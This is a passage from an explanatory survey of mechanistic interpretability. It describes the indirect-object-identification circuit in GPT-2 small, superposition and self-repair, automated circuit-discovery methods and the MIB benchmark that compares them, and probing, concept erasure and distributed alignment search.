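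### Attention heads and the missing name

Attention heads are smaller units than layers, but still few enough to test one by one. Because they move information between positions, they suit tasks where the answer appears earlier in the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

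A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. To find the heads that carry it out, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. This method isolates one link, from a head h to a receiver r, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the end of the residual stream. Ordinary patching measures all of a head's effects, including those through later heads.

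The researchers first run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then rerun the original with head h set to its value from the other version and every other head frozen, and record the input r would receive. Because the other heads are frozen, this input reflects only h's effect on r through the residual stream and the MLPs. In a final run, they give r the recorded input, let the later parts compute normally and measure the logit difference.

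Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) contributed most directly to the right answer. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five tokens each head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers, then looked for the heads that shaped the name movers' queries, and continued in this way back to the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

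| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Marks that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Finds the first "John" and writes its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Does the same using the previous-token marks |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Last word | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
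| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could keep attention away from "John" by carrying either the position of the first "John" or the name itself. One head could do both, because a head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 independent dimensions. It can carry the position along some directions and the name along others, and patching the head replaces both.

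To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from source sentences that changed the position, the name or both. The table gives their average results with illustrative names. Positive numbers are results in favour of "Mary", the right answer to the base sentence.

| Source sentence | Position of repeated name | Repeated name | Logit difference |
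|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | Same | Same | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Same | Unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Same | Swapped | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | Swapped | Same | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | Swapped | Unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

The effects of position and name on the logit difference are nearly additive. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N, where P is 1 if the position is the same and −1 if it is swapped, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, an unrelated or a swapped name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. Because the researchers patched the four heads together, these numbers don't show how much each head contributes. Mueller and colleagues consider heads almost always polysemantic, meaning that they respond to or carry several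 unrelated things, so finding an important head is rarely enough to tell what it does.

### Testing the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves grammar but loses the information about which name repeats.

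Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. With all other heads removed, F(C) differed from F(M) by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, with a difference of 0.1. A faithful circuit can still be missing parts. For example, if a model had two copies of the same mechanism and either was enough, a circuit with only one copy would still be faithful.

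Completeness is meant to catch this. The researchers remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left. For every K within the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. There are about 67 million such sets, so they sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which added one damaging head at a time, found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of this test. The sets mixed heads from several classes and gave little hint of what was missing.

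A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. Some heads matter only when others are absent, so the researchers test each head by first removing a chosen set of other heads, then measuring how much the score changes when they remove that head too. For example, the circuit scored 0.24 without its four S-inhibition heads, and restoring one of them raised the score to 1.01. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, since the weakest head changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

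If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the giver again did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't explain how MLPs contribute, although removing every MLP after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

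### Neurons, and more concepts than neurons

Neurons are the smallest units a network already has, and some have recognisable roles. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Others found neurons for tense, gender and number in a 2019 translation model, and confirmed their roles by intervening on them.

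Most neurons are harder to describe. One neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A leading explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues investigated in 2022. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if few concepts are active at once.

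A network with two neurons can store three concepts this way. Their directions can be 120° apart, with dogs at (1, 0), numbers at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dogs read | Numbers read | French read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
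| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs and numbers | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs, with neuron 1 patched from numbers | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A concept comes out perfectly when it is present alone. Two concepts present together each come out at half strength, and all three together cancel out. Neuron 1 changes with each of the three concepts, so it is polysemantic. As a result, patching it from an input about numbers produces a faint mixture of numbers and French (last row), although neither input involved French.

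There are too many combinations of neurons to test them all by patching. A vector of n neurons has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is about 10²³¹ for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Even the pairs of the model's inner MLP neurons number about 680 million. Patching several neurons together also doesn't undo superposition. In the example, patching both neurons replaces all three concepts at once. Only a direction isolates one concept, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for directions.

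Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, but Arora, Wu and colleagues used its inner neurons. The difference matters because the MLP applies its nonlinear function separately to each inner neuron, but not to each output coordinate, and this favors aligning concepts with individual inner neurons during training.

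They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 inner neurons at each position. Circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, they needed only about 200 neurons. The model behaved almost normally when they replaced every other inner neuron with its average, and largely lost the behaviour when they replaced those 200 instead. Circuits of sparse features were no smaller than circuits of inner neurons. Neurons also need no extra training and are exact parts of the model, while a sparse autoencoder leaves some of each activation unexplained.

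This is good evidence that neurons can form small circuits, but it doesn't show that each neuron is easy to interpret. The agreement sentences follow four templates, and a neuron with many roles may play only one role in those sentences. The second experiment gives more evidence about what neurons represent. It used questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for individual steps and could change the answer by steering them.

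### When removing a part shows almost nothing

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup name movers. When they removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads began copying the name. They suspected that dropout was the cause, since it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer.

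Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They removed a head and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it, meaning the part that doesn't pass through later components. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many later-layer heads showed some self-repair, in several model families. The amount varied so much between prompts that no fixed correction would work, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

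Some of this repair doesn't require a backup component. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is removed.

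Self-repair is one case of a wider problem with counterfactual tests, which check whether an effect would still occur without a given cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still break if only one of them had thrown, so by this test, neither throw is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption. Backup heads are a case of preemption, and a search that removes one head at a time will miss them.

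It isn't clear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Parts with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so each one's contribution can be measured. But researchers often discard parts whose effects fall below a threshold, and duplication can reduce a part's effect below it. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the resulting circuits will disproportionately omit the parts that carry those kinds.

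Effects also don't always carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't. Similarly, one neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Effects reliably carry through only at a bottleneck such as the whole residual stream, which is the hardest unit to interpret. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some components in a circuit that matter only to other components. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small model included a unit that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained how that unit worked. Tracing what activated the unit revealed detectors for numbers and for lists of numbers.

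Researchers have several partial remedies for heads that compensate for one another. They can remove a whole group of similar heads and then search again, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. They can freeze later heads to stop them compensating, as path patching does, although this measures only one link. They can also combine noising with denoising, because denoising can reveal a part that is sufficient but not necessary. Mueller also suggests using more varied inputs, since two parts that look interchangeable on narrow examples may differ on others. Testing every combination is feasible only for very small groups, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million sets of three.

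## How are the parts of a circuit found among thousands of candidates?

Researchers found the IOI circuit, the 26 heads that help GPT-2 small choose the right name, largely by hand. That is slow even with 144 heads, and a list of heads doesn't show which ones pass information to which. Researchers therefore search over edges, the links from one part's output to another part's input. Each part reads what all earlier parts have written to the residual stream, so it has an edge from every one of them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing code, has about 3.9 million.

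To cut an edge, a researcher gives the receiving part the sender's output from the source input, while every other part still gets the sender's current output. Testing each edge exactly takes one model run for every pair of prompts.

### Cutting edges in turn

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), an algorithm called ACDC takes over the patching that researchers had done by hand. It starts with the full graph N and works back from the output. At each part it cuts one incoming edge e and compares the output probabilities with the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero when they are identical. If H is the graph that remains so far, the edge stays cut when

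KL(N ‖ H without e) − KL(N ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise ACDC restores the edge and moves on.

Testing each edge with the earlier cuts still in place helps when parts duplicate one another. In the invented "The key" example, patching head A moved the logit difference by 1, patching head B moved it by 3, and patching both moved it by 7. With a threshold of 3.5, scoring the heads separately would discard both and lose the behaviour. A greedy search discards whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, because removing B after A would move the logit difference by another 6, and removing A after B would move it by another 4. The resulting circuit works, but which head it contains depends on the order of testing.

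Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Other results depended heavily on the settings. For IOI, when ACDC used the logit difference, it missed the heads that lower the right name's score. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with values from source inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

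### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let m(z) be the output measure as a function of one part's activation, with the base input fixed. If the activation is z on the base input and z′ on the source input, a Taylor expansion around z gives

m(z′) = m(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇m(z) + ½ (z′ − z)ᵀ H (z′ − z) + …

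The gradient ∇m(z) lists how fast m changes with each entry of z, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes. The indirect effect is m(z′) − m(z), so dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

IE ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇m(z)

One backward pass, the calculation that supplies gradients during training, gives ∇m for every part at once. Scoring all the parts on a pair of prompts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the model has. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the version for edges, the score is the difference in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input.

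In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with published circuits. EAP recovered the circuit better on two. This surprised them because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does exactly, and the approximation was poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching scores. Apparently, EAP scores can be wrong for most edges and still rank enough of the important ones at the top.

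### When the gradient is flat

A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in an activation z. Suppose the output depends on z through m(z) = 4 tanh(z), an S-shaped curve that levels off near 4, and that z is 3 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Patching lowers m from 3.98 to 0, but the curve is almost flat at z = 3, so an estimate based on the gradient there misses nearly all of the drop.

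| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −3.98 |
| Gradient at the base value | −0.12 |
| Average gradient at 5 points | −2.79 |
| Average gradient at 50 points | −3.86 |
| Gradient and curvature at the base value | −0.47 |
| Gradient and curvature at 5 points | −3.91 |

Swapping the two inputs produces an overestimate instead. The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 12, while the true effect is 3.98. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important parts, and proposes a correction for each.

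Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from one value to the other. Adding up a slope over an interval recovers the total change, so with enough points the estimate approaches the exact effect (rows three and four). Hanna and colleagues adapted the idea to edges as EAP-IG. They run the model on five blends of the two inputs and average the gradients. Since text can't be blended, they blend the token embeddings e and e′ of the base and source inputs. The score of an edge from u to v is then

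(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ⅕ Σₖ ∇ᵥm(e′ + (k/5)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to 5

where ∇ᵥm is the gradient at v's input. Blending also lets researchers use KL divergence as the measure. Plain EAP can't, because the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

This repair is less exact than the one in the table. All activations change together along the path, so the average no longer equals the effect of changing one edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors, measured against exact patching, weren't consistently smaller than EAP's. But EAP-IG ranked the few dozen most important edges better, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because many of the heads it chose had no inputs in the circuit. A slower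 variant, EAP-IG-activations, blends the outputs of the parts instead of the embeddings.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the curvature term of the Taylor expansion, which requires one extra backward pass. If this term is large relative to the gradient term, the first estimate is unreliable. In the tanh example the ratio is about 3. A single correction barely helps there because the change is too large, but correcting in five smaller steps nearly recovers the true effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patched part. When they used only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

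### Learning which edges to keep

Even perfect scores for single edges don't show what happens when thousands are cut together, which is how researchers test a circuit. Mask learning optimises for that directly. In Edge Pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), each edge from part j to part i has an adjustable number w between 0 and 1. Part i then receives

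Σⱼ [ wⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − wⱼᵢ) y′ⱼ ]

where yⱼ is part j's current output and y′ⱼ its output on the source input. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of open edges down. At the end, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1.

Rounding is risky if many masks end up about halfway between 0 and 1, because training never tried the rounded circuit. Edge Pruning reduces this risk by drawing its masks from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, learn the probability of keeping each edge instead. They estimate the effect of cutting an edge completely by cutting it by a random fraction and taking the gradient there. Averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1, that gradient equals the full effect, for the same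 reason that integrated gradients works.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using one GPU and keeping about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

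Choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so only the learned mask found a useful circuit at this size. The method also worked on CodeLlama-13B, though it needed 32 GPUs. On a task about true-or-false expressions, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit of this size is still hard to interpret.

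Researchers normally have to train a new mask for each task. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small. After training on twelve behaviours, the policy also found a faithful circuit for one that was not in its training set.

### How MIB compares the methods

Until recently, most researchers tested their methods on tasks they chose themselves, or checked how much the resulting circuits overlapped with ones found by hand. Overlap can be misleading. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category (for example, that diamonds are gems). Their parts overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% of the performance on categories.

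The MIB benchmark, which also tests for the carry in addition, has a separate track for circuits. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task, since GPT-2 small, for example, can't do arithmetic.

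Each base input comes with fixed source inputs, because the source partly defines the task. If the source for an IOI sentence replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard ranks the methods on a private test set.

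The benchmark defines faithfulness as a ratio. Let m(C) be the logit difference when everything outside circuit C has its source value, m(N) the full model's, and m(∅) the result with every part patched. Then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. To avoid favouring one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the curve in two ways:

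CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where k is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the model, including doing better than it, so 0 is best.

To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. A head in GPT-2 small's first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, while the smallest circuit size allows only 32 edges. A head in the last layer has just two. If a first-layer head matters only because of one link to a later head, an edge circuit can include that link alone, but a node circuit has to count the other 408 as well.

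### What the benchmark found

The first two columns of results show CMD for IOI. The last column shows the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to follow a known IOI circuit. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should score 0.5.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
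| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, edges (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

A random circuit recovers almost nothing even with half of the edges, and the full graph recovers everything. A straight line between those two points gives a distance of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Node circuits did poorly, as Mueller and colleagues expect given how much each node adds to a circuit's size. EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average across the benchmark, though several methods came close. The choice of replacement value mattered as much as the method. On GPT-2 small, EAP's distance was 0.29 with average activations and 0.03 with values from source inputs, which the benchmark also uses to evaluate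 circuits.

Exact edge patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but the worst on the known circuit, where EAP-IG-activations, which approximates it, did far better. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of cutting many together. Neither reason is fully convincing, because too few examples should pull the score towards 0.5, not down to 0.28, and EAP-IG also scores edges one at a time. The learned mask, which does consider many edges together, didn't come first either.

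### The shared task and its successors

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reviews the eight methods for finding circuits that three teams entered. One team combined existing methods by averaging the scores of EAP and both forms of EAP-IG, using EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, and then averaging all four sets of scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the combination reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

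Another team found that the same edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others. They recalculated the edge scores on many random resamples of the data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. This gave some of the lowest distances in the competition, such as 0.01 for IOI in Qwen-2.5, but a poor 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09. A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but failed in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the evaluation metric.

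*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one mask for all circuit sizes. Each part has a learned score, and each training step picks a random size k and converts the scores into mask values that add up to k. This produces a single ranking in which every small circuit is contained in the larger ones. The method, MAttr, ranked first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

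But a circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. CPR also gives half its weight to circuits with more than half the edges, which are too large to be useful explanations. MAttr and integrated gradients scored much closer together on Arora and colleagues' own measure, which gives small circuits more weight and can't exceed 1.

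Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tested MAttr's published circuits and attributed most of their high CPR to scoring above the full model. Across twelve pairings of model and task, the circuits' average CMD was about 0.92, worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits scored in the original benchmark. JuntaLearner, the method the paper introduces, averaged about 0.24. MAttr's circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller sizes, so they are useful for finding parts that promote an answer, but they are poor descriptions of what the model does.

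JuntaLearner is designed to find the backup heads that one-at-a-time tests miss. It patches whole sets of heads together and learns which sets have the largest joint effect, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. It can also hold later heads at their base values so they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary scoring gave the backup name movers a larger effect than the main name movers (0.74 against 0.14). Averaging over different choices of which later heads to hold fixed reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the main ones.

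Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much of a behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is patched, and how much of that effect remains after subtracting the damage to other tasks. Both scores give more weight to small circuits. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 and 0.48 on average across fifteen combinations of model and task, while exact patching of single heads scored 0.64 and 0.47, and MAttr scored 0.55 and 0.36. Accounting for interactions therefore barely improved the circuits on average, even though interactions can badly distort the ranking of particular heads. The clearer gain was speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching.

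## How is a hypothesised concept matched to a subspace?

Circuit searches rank a network's existing parts, such as attention heads and the links between them, so they can't isolate a concept stored as a mixture of neurons. To look for such a mixture, researchers usually start with a hypothesis about the concept, collect inputs for which they know its value, and use an optimiser to find directions in activation space that match the concept. The methods differ mainly in the objective they optimise.

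### Probes and erasure

The simplest method is a linear probe, which computes a score w · h + b from a layer's activations h. Training adjusts w and b until the score separates, say, singular from plural subjects, and w is then a candidate direction for grammatical number. As Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), this training does not use the network's own output, so a probe can find a direction that has no effect on that output.

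A probe can also succeed by memorising its training words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each word a random label, training the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracting its accuracy from that of the original probe. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and nonlinear ones badly.

Concept erasure turns the probe into an intervention. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, the researcher trains a linear probe and deletes its direction from every activation. For a two-valued concept, this means replacing h with

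h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

After one direction is deleted, others usually still predict the concept, so the researcher trains a new probe on what is left, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. On a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before deletion and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Language models are nonlinear too, so they might also recover a concept after linear erasure.

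*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test whether BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, uses the information that probes can read from its activations. The researchers erased one property at a time from the 768-dimensional activations that BERT uses to predict words. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because this experiment left the words visible in the input.

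| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can find where phrases start from BERT's representations far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59% of the time, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase starts slightly when it has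 to guess a word.

Removing 585 of 768 directions is hardly a precise intervention. *LEACE* (2023) gives a much smaller one, based on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The smallest change that achieves this is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued concept this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

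The choice of eraser can change the conclusion. *LEACE* compares its own method, also called LEACE, with INLP by erasing part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech at every layer with LEACE raised the prediction loss by 1.04 bits per byte, while a cruder linear eraser raised it by 2.55. Much of the larger increase presumably comes from damage to other information.

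Erasing a concept, even perfectly, only shows whether a network needs it. A causal abstraction predicts what happens when the concept's value changes, for example that changing "singular" to "plural" would make the network write "are". Probes and erasers choose directions by how well those directions predict labels, so a researcher still has to test this prediction by swapping values along the directions and checking the output.

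### Learning the direction from its effects

Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), puts that check into the training objective. The researcher chooses a high-level model, one of its variables V, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k. Let R be a matrix with k perpendicular rows of length 1, so that Rh gives an activation's coordinates along k directions. An interchange intervention on those directions replaces the base activation with

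h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

This sets the k coordinates to their values on the source input and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. The network then computes its output from the altered activation. The target is the high-level model's output on the base input with V set to its source value. DAS measures the gap between the two outputs with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and adjusts R by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed.

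Suppose that two neurons store a subject's number n (1 for plural, −1 for singular) and the sentence's tense t (1 for past, −1 for present) as

h = n (0.8, 0.6) + t (−0.6, 0.8)

The network recovers each value by taking the dot product of h with the matching direction, and uses the signs to choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". The base sentence is singular and in the present tense, and the source is plural and in the past tense. Replacing only the base's number with the source's should produce "are".

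| Replaced with its source value | Activation | Number read | Tense read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −1 | is |
| Neuron 1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −0.68 | −1.24 | is |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.68 | 1.24 | were |
| Both neurons | (0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 | were |
| Direction (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, −0.2) | 1 | −1 | are |

In the last row, R is the 1 × 2 matrix (0.8, 0.6). The source's coordinate is 1 and the base's is −1, so the formula adds 2 × (0.8, 0.6) to the base activation. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 75% for neuron 1, 25% for neuron 2 and 100% for the direction.

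With two neurons, DAS only has to learn one angle. IIA would be a poor training objective because it changes only in jumps, so it has no gradient to follow. In this example, it is 100% for every direction within 22.5° of the right one. Cross-entropy changes smoothly and is lowest at the right direction, provided that the network becomes more confident as the values it reads move away from zero.

The example also shows how a direction based on labels can be wrong. Suppose 90% of the plural sentences in a dataset are in the past tense and 90% of the singular ones are in the present. The difference between the average plural and average singular activation then points 39° away from the number direction, and swapping along it gives an IIA of only 75%. DAS can avoid this error only if its pairs vary number and tense independently.

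### The equality network

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the same matching task that the hand-built shape network solved, with objects w and x as the first pair and y and z as the second. Rather than building a network by hand, they trained a three-layer network until it made no errors, then tested three algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The results are for 16 neurons per layer and an intervention size of 8, and each is the best of three runs on the training pairs. Guessing would score about 0.50.

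| Variables in the algorithm | IIA, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x, and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
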